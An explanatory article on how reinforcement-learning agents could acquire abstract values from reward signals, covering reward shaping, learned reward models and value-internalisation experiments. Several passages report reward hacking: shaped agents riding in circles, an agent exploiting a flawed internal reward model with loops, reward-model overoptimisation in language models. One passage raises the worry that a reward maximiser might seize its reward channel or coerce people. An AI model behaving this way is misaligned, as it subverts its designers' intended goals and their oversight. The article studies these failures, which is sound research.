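# How artificial agents could learn abstract values from simple reward signals

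## What is a value in an agent that learns from reward?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called an agent, improves by trial and error. The agent acts in an environment (a board game, a warehouse, a conversation), and after each action it receives a number, the reward signal. The learning algorithm then changes the agent so that actions that lead to high numbers become more likely. Engineers have used this method to train programs that play Atari games and control robots, and developers of language models use it to turn text predictors into assistants.

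An agent that learns from reward first acquires low-level valuations, which are likings and aversions tied to particular states, actions or features, such as a liking for one board position or an aversion to a certain wall. People usually mean something more general by values. Someone who values honesty favours the honest course in kinds of situations they have never met, even when nobody is there to praise them for it. An abstract value in this sense is a disposition to favour whatever falls under a general concept, including instances that never brought a reward. Whether particular likings can grow into abstract values matters to designers because a score is far easier to specify than a concept like honesty.

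### Reward and value

Most of the theory assumes a Markov decision process, which *A Theory of Abstraction in Reinforcement Learning* (Abel, 2020) defines with six parts. The states are the possible configurations of the world, and the actions are the agent's choices. A transition function gives the probability of each next state after an action, and a reward function assigns a number to each step. The other two parts are a discount factor and a probability for each starting state. "Markov" means that the current state and action are assumed to be enough to predict what comes next, without the earlier history. A policy fully describes the agent's behavior by giving the probability of each action in every state.

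The agent's objective is the discounted return, which in the notation of Barto, in *Reinforcement Learning*, comes to

r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

where r₁ is the next reward and the discount factor γ is at least 0 and less than 1. With γ at 0 only the next reward counts. As γ approaches 1 the agent becomes more far-sighted and will pass up a reward now for a larger one later.

The value function V(s) is the expected return from state s if the agent follows its policy. Q(s, a) is the expected return if the agent first takes action a in state s and then follows its policy. In practice a learning agent has only estimates of these functions, and "value function" usually means the estimate.

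Reward and value can differ widely for the same state. Abel's example is a grid of eleven cells in which entering one cell gives a reward of 1, entering another gives −1, and entering any other gives 0, with a discount factor γ of 0.99. If every move succeeds and the agent takes the shortest route to the positive reward, the cell next to that reward has a value of 1 and the starting cell, five moves away from it, has a value of 0.99⁴, or about 0.96, though neither cell gives any reward itself. Value in this technical sense is a forecast of reward, which is narrower than the everyday meaning. An agent could predict perfectly that telling the truth will be rewarded without valuing truth in the everyday sense.

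### A tone, a light and some food

Agents seldom know the transition probabilities, so they have to learn values from experience. The best-known method is temporal-difference learning. After a step from state s to state s′ with reward r, the agent changes its estimate for s:

V(s) ← V(s) + α[r + γV(s′) − V(s)]

The term in brackets is the temporal-difference error, the difference between what the step turned out to be worth (the reward plus the discounted value of the next state) and what the agent had predicted. The learning rate α sets how much of this error the agent corrects at once. Because the agent uses its estimate of the next state's value to correct its earlier prediction, it can learn from each step without waiting for the final outcome.

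Suppose a learner hears a tone, then sees a light, then gets food worth 1, and the episode ends. α is 0.5, γ is 0.9, and all values start at 0. In the first episode, the light's value is still 0 when it follows the tone, so the tone's value stays at 0. The light leads to food, the error is 1, and the light's value rises to 0.5. In the second episode, the tone's error is 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45, and half of that raises the tone's value to 0.225, although food has never directly followed the tone. After the third episode, the light's value is 0.875 and the tone's is 0.45. With more episodes, they would approach 1 and 0.9.

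Then the experimenter withdraws the food but keeps presenting the tone and the light.

| Episode | Food | Value of the light | Value of the tone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | yes | 0.5 | 0 |
| 2 | yes | 0.75 | 0.225 |
| 3 | yes | 0.875 | 0.45 |
| 4 | no | 0.438 | 0.619 |
| 5 | no | 0.219 | 0.506 |
| 6 | no | 0.109 | 0.352 |
| 7 | no | 0.055 | 0.225 |

The light loses half its value each time because nothing follows it any more. The tone's value rises at first, because the light was still worth 0.875 when the learner passed from the tone to the light in episode 4. After that, the tone's value falls as the light's does. Psychologists call this decline extinction.

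While the light keeps its value, it can reinforce actions as food does. Suppose that after episode 3 the learner presses a lever in a state worth 0, and the light comes on. The error is 0.9 × 0.875, about 0.79, and an algorithm that strengthens actions in proportion to the error will strengthen the press as much as if it had produced food worth 0.79. The light has become a conditioned reinforcer, which rewards because it predicts a primary reward, one that evolution or a designer fixed in advance. Money is the standard human example. Pavlov described a dog that salivated to a metronome because food had followed the sound. His assistant then showed the dog a black square before starting the metronome, without giving any food, and within ten trials the dog was salivating at the square.

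Through this mechanism, a reward-driven learner can come to like things other than the reward, including things linked to it only by a long chain of predictions. The liking depends on those predictions. If an agent came to favour telling the truth because truth-telling predicted praise, the same updates would gradually remove that liking if the praise stopped and the agent kept learning. If learning stopped after episode 3, the light would keep its value of 0.875.

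### Bonuses that leave the goal alone

Where the primary reward is rare, a designer can add extra rewards to guide learning towards the goal. This is called reward shaping, and it easily goes wrong. In a toy example from Klassen (2016), *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, a bicycle must move right along a short row of states to a goal worth 100, and every step that doesn't reach the goal loses 1. The designer adds a bonus of 3 for each step to the right. A step right now earns 2 and a step back still loses 1, so going back and forth once earns 1. Without discounting, enough of these trips earn more than any goal reward. Klassen also quotes a less artificial case from Randløv and Alstrøm (1998), who rewarded a simulated cyclist for driving towards the goal but didn't penalise it for driving away. It rode in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around its starting point.

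The cure is to charge for the way back. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, assigned each state a number Φ(s), its potential, and added to every step from s to s′ the bonus

F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

They proved that this bonus leaves the optimal policy unchanged: whatever is best with the bonus is also best without it, and the other way round. Adding up the bonuses over three steps, with the usual discounting, shows why:

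[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)]

The terms γΦ(s₁) and γ²Φ(s₂) each appear once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so they cancel, leaving γ³Φ(s₃) − Φ(s₀). After T steps, the sum is γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀). If Φ is bounded, the first term approaches zero as T grows. Every policy's return from a given start state therefore shifts by the same amount, −Φ(s₀), and the ranking of policies doesn't change.

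In tasks that end, the leftover term at the end must also be independent of what the agent did. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (Bahrpeyma, 2026) describes the usual way to ensure this, which is to give every terminal state a potential of 0. Single steps round a loop may still earn a bonus, but going round the whole loop cannot raise the total. In Klassen's row of states, with potentials of 0, 3, 6 and 9, a step right gives a reward of 2 and a step back gives -4. The round trip totals -2, the same as without the bonus.

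A good potential helps the agent learn faster. The bonus lowers the optimal value of every action in a state by Φ(s), so the best choice for Φ would be the optimal value function itself. All optimal values in the shaped task would then be 0, and the agent would have very little left to learn. *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* (Wiewiora, 2003) shows that, for agents that keep their values in a table, a learner that receives the bonus makes the same updates as one that receives no bonus but starts with estimates higher by Φ(s). The two also behave identically under almost all the usual ways of choosing actions. Bahrpeyma warns against extending this result to learners built on neural networks.

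Shaping can mislead an agent. *Policy-Invariant Reward Shaping from LLM Feedback* (2026), which takes its shaping from a language model, stresses that the guarantee covers the policy the agent ends up with, not how fast it learns, and that a bad potential can slow learning without limit. Wiewiora had already noted that if the initial estimates are too low, the time an agent needs just to reach the goal for the first time can grow exponentially with the number of states and actions.

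The theorem is discouraging for anyone hoping to teach an agent a new value. Suppose a program earns reward for each sale, and its designer gives a high potential to states in which the customer has accurate information. The program gains a bonus when it enters such a state and loses it when it leaves, so if lying was the best move before the bonus, it still is. Changing the potential during training does not help either. Devlin and Kudenko showed in 2012, and Bahrpeyma restates, that the terms still cancel as long as each step uses the potential in force when the agent leaves one state and the potential in force when it enters the next.

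Bonuses of other forms can change the goal, with no guarantee of what it becomes. Ng and colleagues also proved that, apart from rescaling the reward, only the potential form preserves the goal in every environment. They traced some well-known failures of shaping to bonuses that lacked this form. *When LLM Reward Design Fails* (2026) gives two examples. A one-time bonus for reaching a milestone can change which course of action earns the most reward, and a bonus at every step can reward an agent for putting off finishing.

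So a new value needs a different kind of signal, one designed to change what counts as success. This could be a new primary reward or an internalised reward, which the agent produces for itself from a learned model of a teacher's rewards. The theorem concerns optimal policies, though, and real agents stop short of them. If shaping works like a starting point, an agent that stops learning early may keep habits that partly reflect it. I would not want a designer to rely on this.

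### Where a value might sit

A question about what a trained agent values can refer to its value function, a learned reward model, or the dispositions of its policy.

*Visualizing the World Model in an Agent's Value Function* (2026) shows how much a value function can represent. The experimenters trained an agent solely to collect reward in Crafter, a survival game. They then changed one detail of an observed state at a time and recorded how the value estimate changed. The estimates reflected the conditions for collecting a diamond and the effect of food and water on health. They also depended on the inventory as an indicator of progress through the episode. The agent learned these rules without being rewarded for learning them, which is encouraging because abstract values require concepts. But everything the value function learned concerned where to find reward.

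A reward model is a separate network that learns to score outcomes, commonly from people's judgements. *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) describes a set-up in which the language model is the policy, the reward model scores its responses, and the scores are used to compute the value estimates that guide training. A reward model may capture a fairly general notion of a good answer, but it may also treat means as ends. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2025) gives the example of Alice, who picks vegetables over ice cream. She may enjoy vegetables, or she may dislike them and want to be healthy. In the second case, a model that represents her as enjoying vegetables treats a value, in the technical sense, as a reward.

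A small mistake of this sort can ruin the result. In an example from Marklund and colleagues, an agent spends most of its time in a common state with a reward of 0. Occasionally it can move to an intermediate state with a reward of −1, and from there to a goal with a large reward, after which it returns to the common state. Suppose the goal's reward is 100 and the wait in the common state averages 100 steps. An agent that heads for the goal gets a total reward of 99 every 102 steps, a little under 1 per step. Now suppose the learned model assigns the intermediate state a reward of 5 because it lies on the way to the goal. Under that model, staying there yields 5 per step and going on yields about 1. The agent stays, and its true reward is −1 per step, the worst result possible. Potential-based shaping avoids this problem because it rewards changes in potential, so an agent gains nothing by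 staying in one state.

The mistake can happen without carelessness. Marklund and colleagues also model people who judge a step partly by where it leads. When the standard method learns from these people's comparisons of single steps, it recovers their value function instead of their reward function, even with unlimited data.

The remaining candidate is the policy, which picks the agent's actions, whether these are single moves or options (subtasks that each run as one long action). Abel sorts learning algorithms by what they estimate, and some estimate only the policy, so their agents have no value function to inspect. The Crafter agent did have a value function, but it served only to adjust the policy during training. A concept could be present in the value function without showing in the agent's behavior. Since an abstract value is a disposition, it has to show in the policy, and value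 functions and reward models are better seen as possible causes of that disposition.

### Three tests of an abstract value

The most obvious test is persistence, or whether the disposition survives when the reward signal is gone. The light in the example fails this test within a few episodes. An agent that has stopped learning passes too easily because its dispositions can't fade, so a harder version of the test withdraws the reward while learning continues. Even then, persistence alone proves little. In 1982 the psychologist Adams trained rats to press a lever for food pellets, then used a nausea-inducing drug to put them off the pellets. Rats that had made 100 rewarded presses cut back sharply, while rats that had made 500 pressed about as much as before. Most people would call the second group's behaviour a habit, because it continued after the pellets had lost their appeal.

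An abstract value must also apply to new instances. A learner that stores values in a table can't use what it has learned to value a bell it has never encountered, so the bell keeps its initial value. Neural networks carry values over to new cases through shared features, but they may rely on the wrong ones. Suppose an agent was rewarded for honest answers about geography. It may have learned to value honesty, accuracy about geography, or a manner of speaking that graders found candid. All three fit the training equally well, so only out-of-distribution cases, which differ from the training situations, can show which one it learned.

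The third test is weighing, because values compete. *Learning the Value Systems of Agents with Preference-based and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) formalizes this. For each value, a function scores every item in a domain, such as an action or an outcome, by how well it serves that value. Together these functions make up the grounding function. An agent's value system is a ranking of the items, ties allowed, that combines the values according to their importance for that agent. Two agents can agree on what is honest and what is kind and still disagree about whether to tell a friend that dinner was bad. To test for weighing, an experimenter has to set the value against something else the agent pursues, reward included, and measure how much of that other thing the agent gives up for the value. The reward signal alone will not reveal this weighing, because it is a single number with the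 trade-offs already made.

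## Can a reward teach a value and then be withdrawn?

A learner that loses its reward unlearns what the reward taught, because it keeps correcting the same estimates. This is why the light lost its value once the food stopped. A designer who wants a value to outlast the teaching has to keep a copy that the missing reward can't change. In *Universal Empathy and Ethical Bias for Artificial General Intelligence*, Potapov and Rodionov (2013) copied the agent's value function, its forecast of future reward. In *Value Internalization*, Rong and Kleiman-Weiner (2024) gave the agent a separate model of its teacher's rewards. Both teams then withdrew the reward and measured what the agent continued to do.

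### Reward as a starter

Potapov and Rodionov object that an agent that maximises reward will look for any way to get it, including seizing the channel through which the reward arrives or forcing people to send high numbers. They conclude that agents should value states of the world rather than rewards, and that the only purpose of a reward is to start value learning. This reverses the textbook position, which they quote from Sutton and Barto, that agents estimate values only to get more reward.

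They develop the idea as a change to AIXI, Marcus Hutter's mathematical model of an ideal agent. AIXI starts out knowing nothing about its environment. It treats the environment as an unknown computer program, and it considers every program that would have produced exactly the observations and rewards it has received in response to its actions. A program q with a length of l(q) bits gets the weight 2^(−l(q)), so a program ten bits shorter than another counts 1,024 times as much. AIXI then scores each plan p by

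Σ 2^(−l(q)) · V(p, q)

where the sum runs over the programs that fit the history, and V(p, q) is the total reward the plan would earn if q were the true environment. It takes the first action of the best plan, observes the result and starts again. No computer can carry this out in full. *Computable Variants of AIXI which are More Powerful than AIXItl* (2018) accordingly treats AIXI as a model for theoretical discussion of the limits of AI.

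AIXI has no place in its design for a value other than reward. Each candidate program generates the whole history as a single unit, and no part of the program has to correspond to a person or a promise. So AIXI would first need a set of states that represent such things.

For this they use a version of the minimum description length principle, under which the best model of some data is the one that minimises the length of the model plus the length of the data written with its help. Potapov and Rodionov (2013), in *Extending Universal Intelligence Models with Formal Notion of Representation*, adapt the principle to data that come in many pieces. Take a thousand photographs of one kitchen. Anyone who describes each photograph from scratch will describe the same cupboards a thousand times. A representation, in their definition, is a program S that can rebuild every piece from a description of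 it. For a given S, the best description of a piece is the shortest, counting both its regular part and the leftover noise. The best S is the one that minimises

l(S) + l(q₁) + l(q₂) + … + l(qₙ)

where qᵢ is the description of the i-th piece. In the kitchen, S would hold what all the photographs share, and a description might come to little more than "kettle on, window open". Descriptions like these are the generalised states to which the agent can attach values.

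The division also shortens the search. Trying all programs of l bits takes about 2^l attempts. Ten descriptions of ten bits each take 2¹⁰⁰ attempts if the agent must find them together, but only 10 × 2¹⁰, or 10,240, if it can find them one at a time for a given S.

The agent then applies the same procedure to its own descriptions. A sequence of kitchen states also has regularities, which a second representation can use to compress the sequence into something like "breakfast". Each level describes the one below it in more general terms. At the lowest level, the agent learns from plain rewards which states are good and bad, and the designer then fixes those values. From then on, people can teach by controlling states instead of rewards. Suppose a household robot has learned that the inside of a cupboard is a bad place to be. When it later reads a guest's letters, its owner shuts it in the cupboard,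 which works as a conditioned reinforcer whose value never fades. The robot can learn something about privacy from its dislike of the cupboard, even though it had no means of representing privacy when it was learning about cupboards.

Fixing values in this way ties them to particular states. If the agent revises its representation, the states change and the values no longer match them. Yet the agent has to build the lowest level of that representation from its earliest and most limited experience. Potapov and Rodionov prefer to add new levels above the old ones rather than rebuild them. In the companion paper, they admit that building from the bottom up is much less robust than fitting all levels together, though far more practical.

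Potapov and Rodionov concede that they can't prove the approach safe, but note that adults teach children in much the same way. In 2012, Hibbard proposed that an agent should first safely learn a model of the world and of everyone's values. Potapov and Rodionov reply that this stage would never end, since people with unknown values keep being born. They also argue that the stage is unnecessary, because an immature agent with a crude model of the world can't form dangerous plans. This second argument works only if the agent's values mature at least as fast as its understanding, and nothing in the design ensures that.

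### A penalty that outlasts the teacher

The experiment omits the hierarchy and tests only whether a stored value lasts. The agent learns by SARSA, a temporal-difference method named for the sequence state, action, reward, state, action. SARSA uses the rule from the tone-and-light example, but replaces V(s) with Q(s, a) and V(s′) with Q(s′, a′), the value of the next action. The agent usually takes the action with the highest Q and occasionally takes a random one.

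The agent's world has a single starting state followed by ten layers of five states. Each action moves the agent to the next layer, or from the last layer back to the start. Every outcome carries a random "somatic" reward between 0 and 1, which stands for ordinary pleasures. One of the five states in the last layer is dangerous, but the somatic rewards don't indicate the danger. During the first stage, the agent also receives a "social" reward of −100 for the only action available in the dangerous state.

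At the end of this stage the experimenters store a copy of the learned Q, which they call Q′. They stop the social penalty and draw new somatic rewards at random. Because of the new rewards the agent can't get by on old habits. It has to learn again, and nothing in its new rewards tells it to avoid the dangerous state. The stored values enter the update as an extra reward:

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α[r + (1 − γ)γₘQ′(s, a) + γQ(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)]

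The factor 1 − γ probably converts Q′, which is already a sum of future rewards, back into a reward per step, though Potapov and Rodionov don't explain it. With γ at 0.9, an agent that receives 1 on every step forever has a Q′ of 10. If it then received that 10 as a reward on every step, its new estimates would climb to 100. Multiplying by 0.1 turns the 10 back into 1 per step, so the estimates stay at 10. The other factor, γₘ, is a weight that the designer sets by hand. Potapov and Rodionov included it so that the designer could exaggerate the social rewards during teaching and compensate afterwards.

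With γ at 0.9 and γₘ at 1, the dangerous action would carry an internal penalty between 9 and 10, while somatic rewards never exceed 1. Unlike a potential-based bonus, this penalty doesn't cancel out over later steps, so it can change which policy is best.

Potapov and Rodionov compared three agents in three kinds of world, averaging over many randomly generated examples. In the deterministic world, each of four actions leads to a fixed state in the next layer. In the random world, each of two actions has two possible outcomes with random probabilities. In the regular world, each of two actions leads with equal chance to one of two neighbouring states. The table gives the percentage of bad states, with the mean total reward per action in brackets. The total includes the social penalty even where the agent no longer received it.

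| World | Penalty continues | Penalty withdrawn | Penalty withdrawn, values memorised |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deterministic | 2.1 (0.48) | 30.2 (0.00) | 2.1 (0.43) |
| Random | 9.2 (0.073) | 78.4 (−1.14) | 8.9 (0.076) |
| Regular | 3.1 (0.16) | 60.0 (−0.85) | 2.1 (0.17) |

Without the penalty, the ordinary agent went back to the dangerous state. The agent with memorised values avoided it about as well as one that was still receiving the penalty.

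It is unclear what total the percentages are taken from. They can't be shares of all actions, because a round takes eleven actions and only the last can be bad. They don't fit as shares of rounds either. If 78.4 per cent of rounds had ended in the dangerous state, the penalty alone would have averaged about 7 per action, but the mean reward was −1.14. The difference between the agents is large enough to hold despite this uncertainty, but "2.1 per cent" shouldn't be read as the chance of an accident.

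Memorising had one apparent drawback. In the deterministic world, the memorising agent visited bad states as often as the agent that still received the penalty, but it earned 0.43 per action instead of 0.48. This is probably because the agent learned Q′ from social and somatic rewards together, so Q′ still includes the value of somatic rewards that no longer exist.

The test supports only one claim about values, that they can persist after the reward is withdrawn. The second stage uses the same states as the first, so the agent never meets a new danger that resembles the old one. Even if it did, it would have no way to notice the resemblance, because Q′ is a table with a separate entry for each action in each state. The test did not cover the ladder of representations, which is the part of the proposal that would yield abstract values.

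### Values taken from another agent

In the second set of experiments, an "adult" agent pursues its own fixed rewards in a world it shares with an "infant" agent. The infant has no teacher. It has to find out that another agent is present and then act on the adult's values, without seeing the adult's actions or rewards.

Potapov and Rodionov first asked whether the infant could detect the adult. They compared two descriptions of the infant's history, one with the environment alone and one with the environment plus a second agent that learns by SARSA. The two-agent description starts out longer because it includes the adult's rewards and a much larger table of transitions. But in the one-agent description the adult's moves look like noise, which takes extra bits to encode at every step. After enough steps the two-agent description was shorter, in both deterministic and random worlds. Potapov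 and Rodionov supplied both descriptions rather than making the infant search for them. They also did not test two-agent descriptions with wrong guesses about the adult's values.

The infant estimates those values by repeating one action in a given state for a while and counting how often that state recurs. If the action suits the adult, the adult will tend to steer back to that state. The infant uses the relative frequencies as Q′ and adds them to its own reward. With this method, the adult's average reward was almost as high as when the infant received the adult's rewards directly, and higher than when the infant pursued only its own. The infant's own reward fell, which Potapov and Rodionov accept as a tradeoff.

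The method assumes that an agent values whatever it returns to. That is reasonable for a program that maximises a fixed reward, but by the same measure a gambler values slot machines. The infant's estimates are again stored separately for each state, so it acquires the adult's particular preferences but no general idea of what the adult cares about.

### A caregiver in a grid

Rong and Kleiman-Weiner took their problem from childhood. Much of what people want comes to them through praise, smiles and correction, and adults reduce these rewards once a child has learned. The behaviour often lasts anyway, although a simple reinforcement learner would drop it. Their explanation is that the child builds a model of the caregiver's rewards and goes on rewarding itself. They define the agent's utility as the sum of two rewards:

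U = R_e + R_s

R_e is the extrinsic reward from the environment, and R_s is the caregiver's social reward, which is available only while the caregiver is present. When the caregiver is absent, the agent's own model supplies an internalised reward, R_i, in its place. If P is 1 when the caregiver is present and 0 otherwise, the whole scheme amounts to

U = R_e + P·R_s + (1 − P)·R_i

and the internalised reward takes over exactly when the social one stops.

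The agent lives in a five-by-five grid with three obstacles and a green square, all in random positions. It can turn on the spot or move forward, and each forward move carries a penalty of 0.045. An episode lasts 20 steps. While the caregiver is present, reaching the green square gives a reward of 0.4, after which the program generates a new grid. The reward exceeds the total penalty for up to eight forward moves, which is 0.36. The agent learns by proximal policy optimisation, a widely used method for training neural networks from reward.

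With the caregiver present throughout, the agent improved until it was close to the best possible performance. When the caregiver left after 6,000 of 12,000 episodes, the number of green squares the agent reached fell rapidly to zero. The learning algorithm was still working properly, because without a reward for reaching the green square, moving forward only lowers the agent's total reward and the best policy is to stay put.

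To sustain the agent's behavior after the caregiver left, Rong and Kleiman-Weiner added a second neural network to predict the caregiver's reward from a state and an action. They trained it on the social rewards the agent had received, giving extra weight to the rare positive ones because a network trained mostly on zeros might learn to predict zero everywhere. Each doubling of the number of rewards cut the network's error on new examples about tenfold. With this internal model, the agent reached green squares at the same rate after the caregiver left as an agent whose caregiver had stayed.

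This agent passes a harder test of persistence than one whose learning has stopped, because its policy kept changing and it could have learned to stand still. The source of its reward, however, had stopped changing.

### From one obstacle to five

A reward model should also help in new surroundings, because it only has to score the present step, while a policy has to get a whole sequence of moves right. If the model still identifies success correctly in an unfamiliar grid, the agent can practise there without a teacher.

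To test this, Rong and Kleiman-Weiner taught agents in grids with one obstacle, then moved them to grids with five. One agent stopped learning when the teaching ended. Another went on learning from its internal reward model, and a third, the "oracle", went on learning from the caregiver's true rewards. Over ten runs, the agent with the internal model did significantly better than the one that had stopped learning (p < 0.05), and its results didn't differ significantly from the oracle's (p = 0.32). The same pattern appeared in hand-picked layouts, with p < 0.01 for the first comparison and p = 0.25 for the second. The exception was a layout of four rooms, where all three agents already did as well as they could.

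A p-value of 0.32 from ten runs doesn't establish that two agents are equally good. The frozen agent is also a weak baseline, since it got no practice in the new grids. Still, the agent improved there without any reward, which Potapov and Rodionov could not test with memorised values.

Only the obstacles changed, so the network had to recognise the same green square in a more cluttered scene. An abstract value would also have to cover successes that look different, such as reaching a blue square that serves the same purpose, but the agent never encountered one.

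### When the internal model is wrong

Rong and Kleiman-Weiner then trained the reward model on a twelfth of the data. After the caregiver left, the agent's internal reward rose while it reached fewer green squares. It had learned to move in loops that the reward model wrongly scored as rewarding.

A small error is enough for this. Suppose the network assigned a reward of 0.1 to turning on the spot in some cell. Turning carries no penalty, so an agent that turned for a whole episode would collect 2, as much as it would get from five visits to the green square before subtracting the penalty for walking. A reward model can be accurate on average and still contain an error like this, and an agent that maximises the model's output will tend to find it. The agent can't tell that anything is wrong, because its own measure of success is rising.

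They turn this into a rule for when a learner is ready for independence. Let B(n) be the benefit of an internal model trained on n social rewards, and C(n) the cost of providing them. Teaching should stop when one more reward would add less to the benefit than to the cost (∂B/∂n < ∂C/∂n). They acknowledge that a learner can only weakly estimate the benefit. They suggest that cultural evolution could have found a good average, but the designer of an artificial agent has no such history to draw on.

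Language models trained against a reward model face the same problem on a larger scale. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, worked out how much optimisation a given amount of feedback can support. Let M be the number of comparisons between answers that the reward model learned from, and let K measure how far the optimised model may depart from the one it started as (the Kullback–Leibler divergence between their answers). The improvement a developer can achieve then grows roughly as

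√min(log M, K)

Once K passes log M, further optimisation does not truly improve the answers and may make them worse. Collecting ten times as many comparisons raises this limit by only about 2.3.

They tested the dependence on M using a large language model in place of the human judge. Smaller models learned to predict its preferences from between 600 and 300,000 comparisons, and the experimenters used each one to pick the best of up to 8,192 answers. The highest true score followed the predicted curve closely, with an R² of 0.992 for the smallest model. A curve in plain log M fitted almost as well, at 0.990, so the experiment is stronger evidence for slow growth than for the square root. Under the formula, 500 times as much feedback raises the achievable improvement by about 40 per cent.

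A caregiver could also return occasionally. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) reports that retraining a reward model on fresh human feedback slows the decline, but that the gains shrink with each round.

### Helping someone else

In their last experiment, Rong and Kleiman-Weiner tried to teach concern for another agent. A boulder blocks a green player's way to the green square. The green player walks to the square if a path exists and otherwise stands still. A red agent can pick up the boulder and put it down elsewhere, and the caregiver rewards the red agent only when the green player reaches the square.

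The results followed the earlier pattern. The red agent learned to clear the path. When the caregiver left after 2,400 of 4,800 episodes, a red agent without an internal model soon stopped helping, while one with an internal model kept helping, including in layouts it had not seen before. These results are averages over three runs.

They compare the internal reward with the "warm glow" people feel when they help. This comparison is generous, because the network had learned to reward an event, a green player on a green square, and an agent that merely liked that sight would behave the same way as one that cared about the other player. The two could be distinguished by testing the agent with a player who wanted to reach some other place, or by making helping require a larger sacrifice. In the experiment, the red agent gave up very little to help, and helping never conflicted with its other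 goals.

What the network learns depends heavily on when the caregiver gives the reward. Rong and Kleiman-Weiner point out that a human teacher might well praise the red agent as soon as it moves the boulder, since its part is then done. An agent that took this praise literally would conclude that moving boulders is the goal. People interpret such praise as a message about what the teacher wants, but the agent in the grid could not.

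### Storing a value or storing a reward

Neither team tried the other's design, so no experiment compares the two on one task. The theory does predict where each should break.

A stored value function depends on the environment it was learned in, because the value of an action depends on where the action leads. Suppose a corridor has an exit at its left end. An agent rewarded for leaving will learn to value each step left more than a step right. If the exit is moved to the right end after the reward is withdrawn, the stored values will send the agent the wrong way, and no experience will correct them. An agent with a stored reward model will also go left at first, but when it comes across the exit, the model will supply a reward and the agent can learn the new route. Potapov and Rodionov did not test their agent on this problem, since they drew new rewards but kept the same map.

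*Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2017) calls a learned reward "disentangled" from a set of dynamics (the rules by which actions lead to new states) if it yields the same best policy as the true reward under all of them. *Transferable Reward Learning by Dynamics-Agnostic Discriminator Ensemble* (2022) describes how a reward inferred from an expert's behaviour can lack this property. The inferred reward may contain a shaping bonus for each action, calculated from the state to which that action led in the original environment. In a new environment the action leads somewhere else, so the bonuses no longer cancel and the best policy changes. Rong and Kleiman-Weiner avoided this problem because their caregiver rewarded outcomes and the agent saw those rewards directly. If the caregiver had praised every step in the right direction, the agent would have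 learned a model of which steps earn praise instead of which outcomes do.

Using stored values as rewards can also keep an agent from its goal, even if nothing in the world changes. Suppose an agent stands next to a goal that gives a reward of 1 and ends the episode, and that it may also wait. With γ at 0.9, going to the goal is worth 1 and waiting is worth 0.9, because the agent can still go on the next step. Now the designer withdraws the reward and instead rewards each action with its stored value multiplied by 1 − γ, or 0.1. Going yields 0.1 once, while waiting yields 0.09 on every step, which comes to 0.9 with discounting, so the agent waits forever. Marklund and colleagues describe this error as treating means as ends, and the scaling by 1 − γ doesn't prevent it. The problem didn't appear in Potapov and Rodionov's world because every action there moves the agent on.

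An agent could avoid the trap by always taking the action with the highest stored value, which here is to go, but it would then stop learning and could not adjust to new rewards. An agent that has to keep learning is better off storing a reward model, given enough data. The typical failure of a reward model is the loop, where the agent seeks out the model's mistakes.

### If the stored value can still change

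Both designs work because the stored part stops learning when the teacher leaves. Brennan, Lo and Zhao (2026), in *Alignment by Socialization*, calculated how long good conduct lasts in a learner that never stops. In each situation their learner can either complete a task or follow a rule of conduct. People reward the rule on n_H occasions, and then an automated scorer rewards only the task on n further occasions. The learner now chooses the task with probability

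(α + n) / (α + β + n_H + n)

where α and β express its initial inclination. With both at 1, it starts out undecided.

After 100 lessons in good conduct, this learner needs 100 contrary experiences before it breaks the rule half the time, and that number grows in proportion to the number of lessons. Lessons do much less to prevent a first violation, because each contrary experience makes a violation more likely and the chances add up over repeated decisions. An observer who checks one decision after each contrary experience will more likely than not have seen a violation after 4 contrary experiences if there were 10 lessons, after 12 if there were 100, and after 37 if there were 1,000. If there were many lessons, a hundred copies acting at once would reach that point after about a tenth as many contrary experiences.

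A learner that forgets does worse. If each experience moves its inclination a tenth of the way towards what was just rewarded, 7 contrary experiences reverse it, no matter how long the teaching lasted. Ordinary temporal-difference learning with a constant learning rate forgets in this way, which is why the light lost half its value each time the food failed to appear. Brennan and colleagues' basic learner also keeps a separate count for every situation, so in a new situation it falls back on its initial inclination, whatever it learned elsewhere.

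Freezing the value prevents this erosion but also blocks correction. Brennan and colleagues make the same point about built-in prohibitions, which later experience can't undo even when they are mistaken. The looping agent in the grid had this problem. Its reward model was wrong, and after the caregiver left, nothing the agent experienced could correct it.

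## How do people get from innate rewards to abstract values?

People are the only known learners that start from simple rewards and come to care about things like justice. A newborn responds to sugar, pain and perhaps a smile. Thirty years later the same person may turn down a promotion rather than sign a false report, although no innate circuit in the baby's brain could have recognised such a report. Rong and Kleiman-Weiner's agents kept their values only because their internal reward had stopped changing, but people keep learning all their lives.

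Two accounts of how people develop abstract values from innate rewards come from researchers who hope to achieve something similar in machines. Steven Byrnes of the Astera Institute divides the brain into a part that learns and a part that steers the learning. Quintin Pope and Alex Turner's shard theory, from 2022, shares much of this picture but gives the steering part a smaller role. Neither account is settled neuroscience. Both rest mostly on argument and everyday observation, and both assume that the brain does reinforcement learning in at least a loose sense, which some neuroscientists dispute.

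### A part that learns and a part that steers

*Two Subsystems: Learning & Steering* (Byrnes, revised January 2026) divides the brain into a learning subsystem and a steering subsystem. The learning subsystem includes the cortex, the striatum and the amygdala, and makes up more than 90 per cent of the human brain by volume. Its connections start with random strengths, so its first outputs are useless twitches, and it becomes helpful only through experience. The steering subsystem is the rest of the brain, mainly the hypothalamus and the brainstem, and genes specify its rules in some detail. When the body is short of food, for instance, the steering subsystem produces hunger, starts rewarding the cortex for getting food, lowers fertility and dulls pain.

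The steering subsystem supplies the primary rewards. In Byrnes's deliberately simplified example, a human and a squirrel have similar learning algorithms in the cortex, but the human brainstem rewards high status and the squirrel's rewards burying nuts. Similarly, the same program can learn chess or Go depending on which game earns it a reward.

The claim that the learning subsystem starts empty means only that its content has to come from experience. Genes may well set the large-scale wiring of the cortex, much as an engineer chooses the layout of an artificial network before training it. Many evolutionary psychologists still reject the claim, because they think evolution built specialised modules into the cortex.

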